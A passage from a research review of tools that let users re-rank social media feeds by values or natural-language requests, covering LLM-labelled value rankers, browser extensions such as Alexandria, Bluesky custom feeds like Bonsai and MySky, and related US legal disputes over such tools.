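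The ranking formula does not use Schwartz's circle of values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose his theory because it describes which values conflict. They claim this as an advantage over *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues' library of values for re-ranking feeds, which draws on several theories. But each slider moves independently, so a user can set both tradition and independent thought to 1, and the system will add the two scores without any sign that these values tend to conflict. The researchers acknowledge that their interface hid some of the conflicts.

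Adding up weighted labels also can't capture preferences about combinations of values. Suppose a user would rather see a post labeled 3 for both security and caring than a post labeled 6 for one and 0 for the other. With weights a for security and b for caring, the mixed post scores 3a + 3b, the pure security post scores 6a, and the pure caring post scores 6b. The mixed post beats the security post only if b is greater than a, and beats the caring post only if a is greater than b. These conditions can't both hold, so no setting of the two sliders ranks the mixed post above both of the others.

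Users also can't set conditions on a value. They can't ask for caring only in posts about politics, for example, because the formula has no term for a post's topic or author. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues imagine a user who raises the weight on achievement to hear about her coworkers' successes, but their system would also show her posts about strangers' successes. They suggest letting people state such wishes in ordinary language, and defend linear weights as a starting point that is easy to interpret and already common in the industry.

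### Whether people could recognise their feeds

The researchers ran two preregistered experiments to test whether users could recognise the effect of the value weights in the finished feed. Participants installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You feed. They then saw two feeds of twenty posts side by side, one ranked by values and one in X's order, without being told which was which.

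In Study 1, 141 people answered the 57-item questionnaire and then made four such comparisons, one for each of their four most important values that appeared in the available posts. The question was which feed contained more content reflecting that value. They chose the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results for single values varied widely:

| Value | Comparisons | Recognised | 95% confidence interval |
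|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to rules | 16 | 93.8% | 81–100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79–97% |
| Concern for everyone's welfare | 55 | 89.1% | 82–96% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% | 73–97% |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% | 62–87% |
| Independent thought | 84 | 72.6% | 63–81% |
| Hedonism | 39 | 69.2% | 54–82% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% | 44–89% |
| Independent action | 71 | 62.0% | 51–73% |
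| Conformity to others' expectations | 17 | 47.1% | 24–71% |

The result for protecting nature was 90%, but it came from only ten comparisons, and the 100% result for power over people came from only four. Results for three values (stimulation, power through resources and conformity to others' expectations) were consistent with guessing.

The values in the openness group did comparatively badly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's feed is already full of novelty and pleasure, so a feed ranked by those values looks much the same. They also think that "independent action" is harder to grasp than "caring". Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't distinguish them from a third, that GPT-4o labels some values less accurately than others.

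A 76% success rate is possible even though people and models agree so little about single posts, because the ranker picks the twenty highest-scoring posts out of about 270 and the participant judges them as a group. Even if a few labels are wrong, participants can still tell a feed with fifteen posts about caring from one with three.

In Study 2, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Everyone saw all nineteen sliders, but the researchers randomly limited each person to changing up to one, two, three, four, five or all nineteen. After adjusting a practice feed, participants tried to identify the feed ranked by their settings in four new samples of their posts. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more.

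The planned analysis found no significant steady decline with each additional slider. The drop from one slider to several comes from an exploratory analysis (p = 0.02), so it is less certain, although an earlier pilot showed the same pattern. People who could use all nineteen sliders did about as well (61.0%) as those who changed a few.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If participants had a 50% chance of guessing correctly when they didn't recognise the feed, a success rate of 72.6% means they recognised it about 45% of the time, and 61.5% means about 23%. By this rough estimate, most people who combined several values could not tell the resulting feed from X's own ranking.

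Users may find it hard to tell their value-ranked feed from X's ranking because X's feed already contains some of what they want. In a follow-up, 69 people compared their value-ranked feed with a random shuffle of the same pool. People with one slider correctly identified the value-ranked feed 71.1% of the time, and people with nineteen sliders did so 69.4% of the time. The nineteen-slider group had only 37 people, so this result is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that users can recognise a blend of many values and that such a blend is closer to what X already shows.

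Recognising a feed is also different from preferring it, and neither study had participants say which of the two feeds they would rather read. A person can identify a feed full of posts about obeying the rules without wanting to read it. The measure may even favour dull feeds, because a feed saturated with one value is the easiest to spot. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues see a danger in saturation for other reasons, and suggest capping how far users can shift a value.

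### What people chose when they had all nineteen sliders

The most informative group for the nurse's case is the 47 people in Study 2 who could move every slider. The researchers correlated each person's slider settings with their questionnaire answers. The correlation was positive for 44 of the 47 and averaged 0.39. So people with strong security values tended to raise the security slider, but most of the variation in the settings remains unexplained.

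Even that figure may overstate how much people want a feed that matches their values in life. Participants had answered 57 questions about those values just before using the sliders, and their task was to create a feed that best matched their values. That task differs from what someone who opens X to read about football would do at home.

Interviews suggest what might explain the rest of the variation. The researchers asked another thirteen people, recruited through university mailing lists, to think aloud while using the sliders. Several thought first about topics. One wanted posts about AI and raised achievement to get them, which also brought up posts from a motivational speaker they liked. Another valued nature but lowered it, because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". The same person used Twitter for "unserious purposes" and would have preferred value controls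 on Instagram. These people have values much as Schwartz describes them, but what they want from a feed depends on the platform and on why they opened it.

The researchers also tested whether users follow the circle by raising neighbouring values together and giving opposed ones different weights. They report that users do, based on an average correlation of −0.15 between the distance separating two values and the product of their weights. That correlation is weak. The paper's distance formula also gives the highest number to the closest pairs, which would reverse the correlation's meaning, so either the formula or the interpretation contains a mistake.

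The sliders changed the order of posts a great deal. Kendall's tau between the value-ranked and engagement-ranked feeds averaged 0.06. Tau is the share of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both feeds minus the share that appear in the opposite order, so about 53% of pairs kept their order and 47% swapped. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current algorithms "do not reflect the values that users want to see". Random labels would also produce a tau near zero, so the figure shows that the new order differs from X's but not that it is closer to users' wishes. Tau also covers only the order of posts that X had already selected, and that selection could suit users' values even if the order doesn't.

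To see which values were most prominent, the team added up the labels in each feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. The second post counts 63% as much as the first, and the twentieth 23% as much. The maximum total for a value is about 42, reached if all twenty posts score 6. In X's feeds, hedonism totaled 8.9 and stimulation 7.1. The values that Schwartz classes as personal averaged 4.1, and the social ones averaged 1.6. On the 0–6 scale, the average post scored only about 1.3 for hedonism, the most common value, and 0.2 for a typical social value. These totals measure how common each value was in the feed, and the study of X's amplification showed that this can differ from what the ranking promotes. The totals for hedonism and stimulation would also be too high if GPT-4o leans toward openness as the models in Chetvergov's test did.

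In the value-ranked feeds, all four groups of values rose:

| Group | Average rise in the total |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 4.5 |
| Openness to change | 3.8 |
| Conservation | 1.3 |
| Self-enhancement | 1.3 |

All the values could rise together because the formula favours posts that express many values over posts that express none. A post that scores a faint 1 on each of five raised values ranks above a post that scores a clear 4 on only one of them. The value-ranked feed is therefore more value-laden overall, which may not suit people who want some posts that express no particular value.

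The large rise in self-transcendence fits Epstein and colleagues' finding that X's ranking demoted posts expressing caring and concern for everyone's welfare. Openness to change already dominated these feeds, and people who got the controls ended up with even more of it. That is harder to reconcile with the view that engagement ranking shows people more novelty and pleasure than they want.

The makeup of the sample may partly explain this pattern. In Study 2, 52% of participants were Democrats and 12% were Republicans, and Democrats on average place less weight on tradition and security. A sample with more Republicans might have raised conservation further. All participants lived in the United States, so the study offers no evidence about places where people rank the values or interpret the same post differently.

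### A pool that engagement has already filtered

In both experiments, the system could only reorder posts that X had supplied. Each comparison used roughly 200 to 270 posts from the For You feed, all of which X had already selected as posts the user was likely to engage with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore left engagement out of their formula.

This makes the experiments easier to interpret, because both feeds come from the same pool, but it also limits what the weights can do. If no post in the pool is about protecting nature, setting that slider to 1 changes nothing. In Study 1 the researchers skipped any value that no available post expressed, so the 76.1% excludes those cases. A platform could apply the same weights when it first searches for candidate posts, which would probably make their effects, good or bad, much larger.

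The pool would also change over time. Each participant used the system in a single session, so X's feed had no time to adapt. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask what would happen if people engaged more with the value-matched posts at the top of their feeds. X would record those likes and replies and might start supplying more posts of the same kind. The re-ranker would then select for the user's values from a pool that already leaned toward them.

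## Browser extensions that re-rank a live feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues re-ranked posts they had already collected. For everyday use, a ranker has to work inside the site, on posts that arrive as the user scrolls. This is possible with a browser extension, a small program that can, with permission, alter the pages a browser displays. Researchers don't need the platform's cooperation to use one, so they can test rankings that a company would never try.

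### How an extension gets between the platform and the page

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers, receives a batch of about 35, and displays them. An extension can change the batch after it arrives and before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide for other researchers, describe how:

1. As the page loads, the extension replaces the function that the page uses to request data with its own version.
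2. When a batch of posts arrives, the new function holds it back and passes the posts to the rest of the extension.
3. The extension scores the posts itself or sends them to a server that does so, often with a language model.
4. The extension hands the posts to the page in their new order, and the page displays them as if X had sent them that way.

The same team used this method, with scoring on a server, for the X experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). An extension can also rearrange the posts on the screen after the page displays the feed. This is easier to program but works less well for some changes, such as adding posts.

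An extension that sorts each batch separately can't move a post from the third batch to the top of the feed. An extension can rank more posts together by imitating scrolling, so that X sends several batches before the user sees any of them.

### Moving, removing and adding posts

Lowering a post is the easiest change, because the extension already has the post. It holds the post back, counts the others the user scrolls past, and inserts it at its new position, perhaps 100 places further down. A user who stops after 60 posts never sees it, even though the extension hasn't deleted it.

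An extension can also remove posts altogether, as an ad blocker removes ads. Whether a post is removed or moved down, another takes its place. If a cat video replaces an insult, the reader's mood may improve because the insult is gone or because the video is there. Piccardi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record what people saw.

Raising posts is harder, because the extension, like the nineteen-value ranker, can only raise what the platform has sent.

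An extension can get around this limit by adding posts. It could monitor accounts that often publish suitable posts, copy posts from another user's feed, or show posts that the researchers created. Somebody has to choose which accounts to monitor, and collecting their posts can be expensive. A copied post may expose private information or make little sense to a different reader. If the like, reply and share buttons on a created post don't work, users will notice that something is wrong.

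The nineteen-value ranker and Alexandria, the extension described below, only re-order posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a research competition, also let its rankers add and remove posts. This matters when comparing results, because an experiment that adds friendly posts to a feed tests the effect of those posts as well as the ranking.

### Delay, phones and changes by the platform

Scoring posts delays the feed, and people don't wait long for a page to load. In the research that Piccardi and colleagues review, users generally tolerated a two-second wait, liked a site noticeably less after four seconds, and often gave up or turned to something else after about ten. In their own experiment, with 1,256 participants, scoring added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. Only 24 people (1.9%) mentioned noticing a delay in a survey afterwards. Others may have noticed without mentioning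 it, but the delay clearly didn't bother many people. Delays in scoring later batches are less noticeable because X loads those posts while the user is still reading earlier ones.

Phones are a more serious obstacle. Piccardi and colleagues have tested their extension only on desktop computers. Modifying a platform's official mobile app may break its terms of service, and security features in the app stop outsiders from reading or changing the data it receives. A developer could build a separate app that displays the mobile website and re-ranks it, but Apple might refuse to distribute it. Some mobile browsers had begun to support extensions when the researchers wrote, but only in a limited way. For now, someone who re-ranks X on a laptop still sees X's own ranking in the phone app.

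An extension may also stop working without warning if X changes the format of its data. And if an extension pushes certain posts so far down that the user stops engaging with them, X may send fewer of them. That could suit the user, but it makes an experiment harder to interpret, because the feed then reflects both the extension's re-ranking and X's response to it.

### How 145 values became 78

Alexandria, which Kolluri and colleagues presented in May 2026, uses this kind of extension to rank X's For You feed by values. To avoid committing to a single theory, the researchers combined six lists containing 145 values in total. Three come from psychology and the study of culture: Milton Rokeach's value survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The other three concern online services: the values for recommender systems that Stray and colleagues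 compiled, a list of what Reddit communities care about, and a study of the Chinese platform Weibo.

Two researchers first removed the values that a model couldn't sensibly detect in a post. They cut "control over your recommender" because it describes a platform, "diversity of content" because no single post can show it, and "personal preferences" because it depends too much on the reader. This left 111 values. Without "diversity of content", users can't ask Alexandria for variety and can only raise many different values in the hope that the result is varied.

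The team then trimmed the definitions so that they would apply to any post. For example, the Weibo study had defined "caring for others" in terms of users' responses to tourism marketers, and the team removed the reference to marketers.

To remove duplicates, the researchers collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds and had a language model label the values in them. When the correlation between two values across the posts was 0.6 or higher, they kept the first value and dropped the second. This removed another 33 values and left 78. More than 97% of the labelled posts expressed at least one of these, so the library applies to nearly every post on X.

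The merging rule is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Two values can appear together on X without meaning the same thing, and Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have merged values others would keep separate. The outcome can also depend on the order of the list. Suppose value B correlates at 0.65 with both A and C, while A and C correlate at 0.4. If A comes first, the procedure drops B and keeps A and C, but if B comes first, it drops both A and C.

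### From chosen values to a new order

Few people would read 78 definitions before looking at their feed, so Alexandria starts with five values: "a world at peace", "education and entertainment", "knowledge, informativeness", "appreciation" and "collectivism". The researchers chose these by turning each value's name and definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouping the values into five clusters, and taking the most central value from each. The user can raise, lower or ignore each one.

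Alexandria then suggests ten more values. It averages the numbers that represent the values the user has chosen, counting lowered values as negative, and picks the remaining values closest to that average. This works well for finding more values to raise, but the negative sign makes it less useful for finding values to lower. Someone who lowers collectivism because they dislike pressure to conform becomes less likely to see "adherence to norms" suggested, although they might want to lower that too. They can still find it in the full list, where sliders set the strength of each choice from 0.1 to 1.

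When the user opens X, the extension silently scrolls through the For You feed and gathers about 70 posts. A server sends them to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the model used in the nineteen-value ranker. For each value the user has chosen, GPT-4o-mini labels every post 0 if the value is absent, 1 if the post expresses it weakly, and 2 if strongly. The server then sorts the posts by the same weighted sum that the nineteen-value ranker uses.

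The whole process takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to supply enough posts. That is two to three times the delay in Piccardi's experiment and, based on earlier research, likely to cause some annoyance. The process runs again whenever the user changes a setting or scrolls far enough to need more posts.

To check the labels, the researchers took two values from each of the six lists and had five people rate 30 posts for each value. The model agreed with the human raters on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% across values. On the scale from 0 to 2, it was off by 0.45 on average, while a single person was off by 0.61 from the average of the other four. As with the nineteen-value ranker, figures like these can make a model look more accurate than it is if most posts don't express the value in question. The check also covered only twelve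 values, which left most of the library untested in this way.

### Twelve interviews

Kolluri and colleagues first watched twelve people use Alexandria on their own feeds, in interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. Each person started with one of the six lists, without knowing a larger library existed, and then tried all 78 values. Ten of the twelve preferred the full library. Some said it let them be more specific, and others found wordings that made more sense to them.

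However, all the participants tried the small list first, so by the time they reached the full library they had practised re-ranking a feed and thought about what was missing. Reversing the order for half of them would have shown how much the order affected the results.

In interviews, participants also described learning by trial and error. One participant's first settings brought up a lot of politics, so they went back to work out which values to lower. Another saw "obedient" in the list, thought of videos by "trad wives" (women who promote traditional roles for wives), and decided it wasn't for them. Many had no particular values in mind until they read the list. Alexandria may therefore shape people's stated preferences as well as record them.

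### What people did with 78 values

For the larger experiment, the researchers recruited 257 American users of X. They randomly gave 44 people the full library and each of the other 213 one of the six lists. After the first re-ranking, participants had ten minutes to change their settings and look at the results. They re-ranked their feeds 6.8 times on average, with little difference between the full library (6.5) and the single lists (6.9).

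People with the full library raised or lowered 49% of its values on average, or about 38 each. Re-ranking 70 posts therefore required around 2,700 labels each time, and each value had only a small influence on the order. In the experiments with nineteen sliders, people who changed several were worse at recognising their own feed than people who changed one. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test recognition, so it is unclear whether anyone could tell a feed with 38 active values from X's own.

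People most often raised the values "knowledge, informativeness" (72%), "usefulness" (57%) and "wisdom" (55%). They most often lowered "spam, reposts, bots" and "collectivism" (43% each) and "adherence to norms" (41%). Knowledge and collectivism were both on the opening screen, which is probably part of the reason so many people adjusted them.

The researchers also averaged the weights that people gave each value, on a scale from −1 to 1:

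| Value | Full library | Single list |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Usefulness | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Quality of content | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Wisdom | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Care, compassion, empathy | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Equality | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Restraint | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Adherence to norms | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Spam, reposts, bots | −0.33 | −0.70 |

Several of the popular choices, namely cheerfulness, usefulness, quality and freedom from spam, are not values in Schwartz's sense. People want these things from a feed whatever they care about in life, and none of the nineteen sliders offers them. This supports the suspicion that a questionnaire about life values measures something slightly different from what people want in a feed.

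"Restraint", Hofstede's term for strict social norms that hold back people's enjoyment, was one of only two values that people consistently lowered both in the full library and in a single list. Users who tried to get rid of it were relying on the model's least accurate labels in the test, which had an average error of 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 2.

### Did specific values replace broad ones?

The weights for 18 values differed significantly between the full library and the single lists, and 17 of the 18 moved toward zero in the full library. The clearest case is equality, whose weight fell from 0.50 to 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues call this displacement and suggest that people who could choose more specific values, such as "broadminded" (0.23), "tolerance" (0.13) or "care, compassion, empathy" (0.30), no longer needed the broad one. The exception was "adherence to norms", which people ignored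 on average in its original list but lowered in the full library.

This is plausible for equality, but people with 78 options and ten minutes may also have spread their attention more thinly. Weights were lower in the full library even for values with no obvious, more specific replacement, such as "spam, reposts, bots", whose weight halved. Across the sixteen values that people consistently raised or lowered in both conditions, the average strength was about 0.52 in the single lists and 0.32 in the full library. Equality fell much further than that, so replacement by more specific values may still be part of the explanation, but the study included no question about why people had left a value alone.

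The values people said were missing are better evidence for a large library. Among those who had only one list, 84 named a value they wanted and couldn't find. Two researchers independently checked these requests against the full library, and both judged that it covered 55 of them. Their agreement was only moderate, but 55 is a cautious figure because it excludes requests that only one of them judged covered. The full library still lacked some requested values, including wealth, which Schwartz's theory does contain, and identities such as "queerness".

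Neither study measured lasting effects. Nobody used Alexandria for more than one session, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants preferred the re-ranked feed to X's. Kolluri and colleagues' open questions include whether people would engage less and whether they would eventually go back to engagement ranking. They also warn that users might create bubbles of values they agree with, though ten minutes of use was too short to show whether this happens.

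### Who else sees the feed

An extension that scores posts on a server has to send a copy of the user's feed there. With Alexandria, the posts go to the researchers' server and then to OpenAI. Most of them are already public, but a feed can include posts from private accounts, whose owners have not agreed to have them shared this way.

The settings are sensitive too. Values correlate with political views, so a record of which values a person raised and lowered gives some indication of how they vote. Kolluri and colleagues store these settings together with the feeds, and replace each user's X identifier with a code before it leaves the browser. This offers some protection, but a stored feed can still identify the user, since few people follow exactly the same accounts.

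The best remedy is to score posts on the user's own computer, so that no data leaves it. Piccardi and colleagues recommend this when the model is small enough to ship with the extension. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that future versions could run a language model locally or on dedicated machines. Dedicated machines would keep the posts away from OpenAI, but users would still have to trust whoever ran the machines.

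### Gobo, an earlier attempt

The idea of letting users control a feed from outside the platform predates language models that can label values. In 2017, Ethan Zuckerman and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released Gobo, a separate website that imported posts from the people a user followed on Twitter and Facebook. In *Who Filters Your News?*, Zuckerman (2017) imagined people challenging themselves with unfamiliar perspectives one day and relaxing with the funniest posts the next.

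Gobo let users hide some posts with simple filters for seriousness, rudeness, virality, gender and brand posts. Rubinovitz explains in *Gobo.social* that moving the politics slider toward "lots of perspectives" instead added posts from news outlets that the user probably didn't read. Gobo also told users why it had shown or hidden each post, which would be difficult in Alexandria because it uses a weighted sum of dozens of labels.

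Gobo started from followed accounts, so engagement ranking had not already filtered its pool of posts. But it remained an experiment. The team took the site offline when the project moved to the University of Massachusetts in 2022, and Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Gobo.social* (2022) admitted that it had been "slow and sometimes hard to use". Later that year, Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Gobo 2.0* (2022) announced plans for a new version and called the original essentially an interesting tech demo.

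### Whether a platform can forbid it

Zuckerman went on to test whether American law protects such tools. British developer Louis Barclay's extension Unfollow Everything emptied a user's Facebook feed by unfollowing every friend, group and page. According to Fortune (2024), Barclay withdrew it in 2021 after Meta, then called Facebook, threatened legal action and banned him from the platform for life. Zuckerman wanted to release a similar extension and study its effects on users, but feared the same treatment.

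In May 2024 Zuckerman asked a federal court in California to declare the tool lawful in advance. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* sets out his claims. The main one relied on Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects those who give people the technical means to restrict access to material they find objectionable. It is part of Section 230, the law best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. If that argument failed, Zuckerman wanted the court to rule that the tool did not break Facebook's terms or the federal and Californian laws against hacking. Three civil liberties groups supported him, arguing in EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) that Congress had meant to protect tools that empower users.

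The legal scholar Eric Goldman objects to this use of the clause in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, arguing that it would turn a defence into a weapon and in effect force platforms to give outsiders access. A value ranker faces a further difficulty because the clause is about restricting access. Moving posts down a feed arguably restricts access to them, but it is less clear that moving others up does.

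The court did not decide these questions. In November 2024, Judge Corley dismissed *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Corley, 2024) because Zuckerman hadn't built the extension, so nobody could say exactly how it would interact with Facebook. She wrote that the dispute "must be about this tool, not a tool". She also found that Meta's threats against other developers gave Zuckerman too little reason to expect a lawsuit. He was free to return to court, but the institute now lists the case as concluded. A developer in the same position would apparently have to write the software, and perhaps wait for a threat, before finding out whether it was legal.

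In March 2026 a judge partly answered this question in a case about shopping. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. The judge ordered Perplexity to stop, finding strong evidence that it had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier decision against a company that kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

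The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, overturned the order on 4 August. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court decided that the assistant is a tool and the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

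The same reasoning should help extensions like Alexandria, which run in the user's browser, under the user's own login, and only read and rearrange posts that X has sent to that user. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned the court in a brief that Amazon's reading of the law would also threaten browser extensions that researchers use. A service that logged in to users' accounts from its own servers would look more like the company in *Power Ventures*.

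But the judges ruled narrowly, on a preliminary order, one meaning of one word, and the facts of this assistant. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court left open other legal theories, and the possibility that a developer who controls a tool closely enough counts as the one gaining access. Alexandria's server ranks every feed and keeps a copy, so a platform could argue that the researchers do more than supply a tool.

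The ruling also leaves users exposed to action by the platform. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers. A social media company would hardly need to sue, since it can close the account of anyone who uses an extension it forbids.

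## Feeds that users describe in words or adjust on open networks

On Bluesky, a network that looks and works much like X, users can replace the ranking without an extension. Anyone can publish a feed, and users can add it to their app next to the default ones. Bluesky introduced these custom feeds in May 2023, according to its *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023). They are the fullest working example of middleware, because the outside service chooses the posts as well as their order.

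### What the service receives and what it sends back

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open technical standard. Public posts, likes and follows flow through it in a continuous stream that, as atprotocol.dev's *Building Transparent Algorithmic Filters in AT Protocol with Sky Feeder* points out, anyone can read. A custom feed works like this:

1. The service reads the stream and stores the posts or likes it may need.
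2. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends the service a request that identifies the user.
3. The service replies with an ordered list of post identifiers, without the posts themselves.
4. Bluesky fetches the posts, leaves out any that the user's own blocks and filters exclude, and displays the rest.

An extension on X receives a few dozen posts that X has already selected, whereas a Bluesky feed service can pick any public post it has stored. Bluesky feeds also work in the phone app, which extensions can't alter. But the feed service can't change the app, for instance by adding a slider beside each post, so users usually have to adjust their settings on a separate website.

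Creators can also move a feed without losing its audience. *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 3*, on longform.social, describes a triathlon feed made in 2023 on another company's servers. Its creator changed one record to point the feed to a PC on their shelf, and its twenty-odd followers didn't have to do anything.

Whoever runs the feed pays for it, and the cost depends mostly on how much data the service needs about each post. The popular feed For You needs only a record of who liked what. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently. AT Protocol's *Serving the For You feed* (2026) describes how its creator, who goes by spacecowboy, runs it on a home gaming PC. The software developer Simon Willison puts the running cost at $30 a month, including $20 for electricity. By contrast, AT Protocol's *MySky* estimates that analysing and indexing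 every post on the network as it appears costs thousands of dollars a month.

### Bonsai: from a sentence to a feed

Researchers at Princeton used Bluesky's openness to build Bonsai, which lets people describe a feed in ordinary words. For example, someone might ask for funny posts about dogs and news of the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political (Schwarz, 2026, *What happens when social media users take back control?*). Bonsai turns such a request into a feed in four stages (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2025, *Bonsai*).

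During planning, GPT-4o reads the request and suggests sources, which can be accounts, hashtags, search terms, lists or other people's custom feeds. To find them, it searches a database of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs" (sets of accounts that someone has put together for others to follow). It also splits the request into short written preferences. The user can edit the sources and preferences, and marks each preference as "strongly preferred", "preferred", "shown less often" or "never shown".

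**Sourcing.** Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days. After that it looks for new posts every half hour.

To curate a feed, Bonsai has GPT-4o read each post, including any images, and score its relevance from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred material gets 8 to 10, preferred material 5 to 7, and anything the user didn't mention 3 or 4. Posts the user wants to see less often get 1 or 2, and Bonsai removes posts that score 0.

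Bonsai ranks posts by relevance, recency and popularity. The user picks one of four presets, such as "Focused" or "Trending", which give these measures different weights. Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the reposts and twice the replies. Bonsai combines the three measures with a weighted Borda count, which gives each post points for its rank on each measure, multiplies the points by the measure's weight and adds them up.

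With three posts, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. In this invented example, the first set of weights is 0.6 for relevance and 0.2 each for recency and popularity, and the second set is equal:

| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity | Total, mostly relevance | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenal team news | 9 | 5 hours | 40 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Dog video | 8 | 2 hours | 300 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
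| Viral joke about printers | 3 | 30 minutes | 900 | 0.8 | 1.33 |

With equal weights, the printer joke comes first, although the user never asked for anything like it. A Borda count uses only the order of the posts, so the drop in relevance from 8 to 3 counts no more than the drop from 9 to 8. The choice of preset can therefore affect the ranking as much as the wording of the request.

Bonsai ignores what the user likes, replies to or lingers over, but engagement still affects what it shows. Other people's replies, including angry ones, make a post more popular, and some of the feeds Bonsai draws on may rank by engagement.

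### Fifteen people and thirty-six feeds

El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai in August 2025 with 15 Bluesky users, who had access to it for a median of 11 days. The researchers interviewed each person for 45 minutes at the start and again at the end. Participants built 36 feeds and regenerated them 103 times. Together they opened the feeds about 1,400 times a week, but use varied widely: one person opened them 8 times a week and another 264 times.

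Participants' experiences fell into three groups:

- Four people put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it was worth it. One spent an extra five minutes adding accounts to a college sports feed, which "sharpened the feed dramatically".
- Five were satisfied with their first feed, made few changes and saw little point in making more.
- Six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another that worked better.

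People who liked Bonsai often praised its filtering. One participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics and still saw political posts. With Bonsai they could read researchers' posts about their work without seeing the same people's posts about politics, whereas muting an account hides both. Others enjoyed liking posts without worrying about how it would affect their feed.

Participants complained most often about the effort involved and about not knowing what the system was doing. They couldn't see which source a post came from, so they didn't know which sources to drop. One asked for posts from people nearby and from accounts their contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on either but built a feed anyway, and the participant found it overwhelming because everything in it came from strangers. Another participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy in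 my social media experience".

A few people worried about echo chambers. One thought they were also creating an echo chamber in ordinary feeds, but said that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Another wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when others had to live through the conflict. This discomfort might make people filter less than they would by tapping "not interested".

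The researchers also had seven annotators rate how well 420 posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds matched the users' requests. The annotators judged 70% relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% not relevant, and thought the system should have excluded 7% because the user had asked not to see such posts. That would be about two posts in a session of thirty. The 70% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If half the posts in the user's ordinary feed would also have counted as relevant, Bonsai's contribution would be fairly small.

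All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no comparison group. It shows that people can build feeds this way and that some enjoy them, but it can't show whether the feeds made anyone better off or whether the six disappointed people are typical. El Malki and colleagues also note that Bluesky's own engagement-based feeds are weaker than those of X or Instagram, which probably made Bonsai look better.

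### MySky: a ranking with its settings on display

MySky gives everyone a working personalised feed and then lets them change how it works. Jonathan Stray, who led the 2022 paper on building values into recommender systems, runs it with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. They changed its name from GreenEarth in August 2026 because most people thought it was a feed about climate change, as Stray (2026) explains in *GreenEarth is now MySky*.

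The settings panel follows the order of the ranking process. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show it with these settings:

| Stage | What the user can change |
|---|---|
| Sources | Time window (7 days); accounts the user follows (30%); posts those accounts liked (20%); authors and topics the user has liked (25%); popular posts (25%) |
| Ranking | Engaging (0.50); constructive (0.50); politics (1.0) |
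| Diversification | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics |

The source percentages add up to 100, so raising one visibly lowers the others. The nineteen independent value sliders don't show this trade-off.

The engagement score works much as it does on X. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the constructiveness score builds on text classifiers developed through Perspective API, a Google service. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the score, while scapegoating, generalisation, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. An angry post can still score well if it gives reasons.

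By default, the feed weights engagement and constructiveness equally. Turning constructiveness down produces something close to a conventional feed, while turning engagement down ranks posts mainly by how constructive they are. But users can't change what "constructive" means. Someone who thinks moral outrage is the right response to an injustice can reduce the penalty on outrage only by lowering the weight of the whole score, which would also remove some of the reasoning and curiosity from their feed.

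In AT Protocol's article, Stray calls this ranking "bridging". The term usually means looking for posts that people on different sides of a divide approve of. MySky scores a post by its wording, which is at best a stand-in for that approval. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a longer-term plan to consider who responds well to a post and where those people are in the network, which would be closer to the usual meaning.

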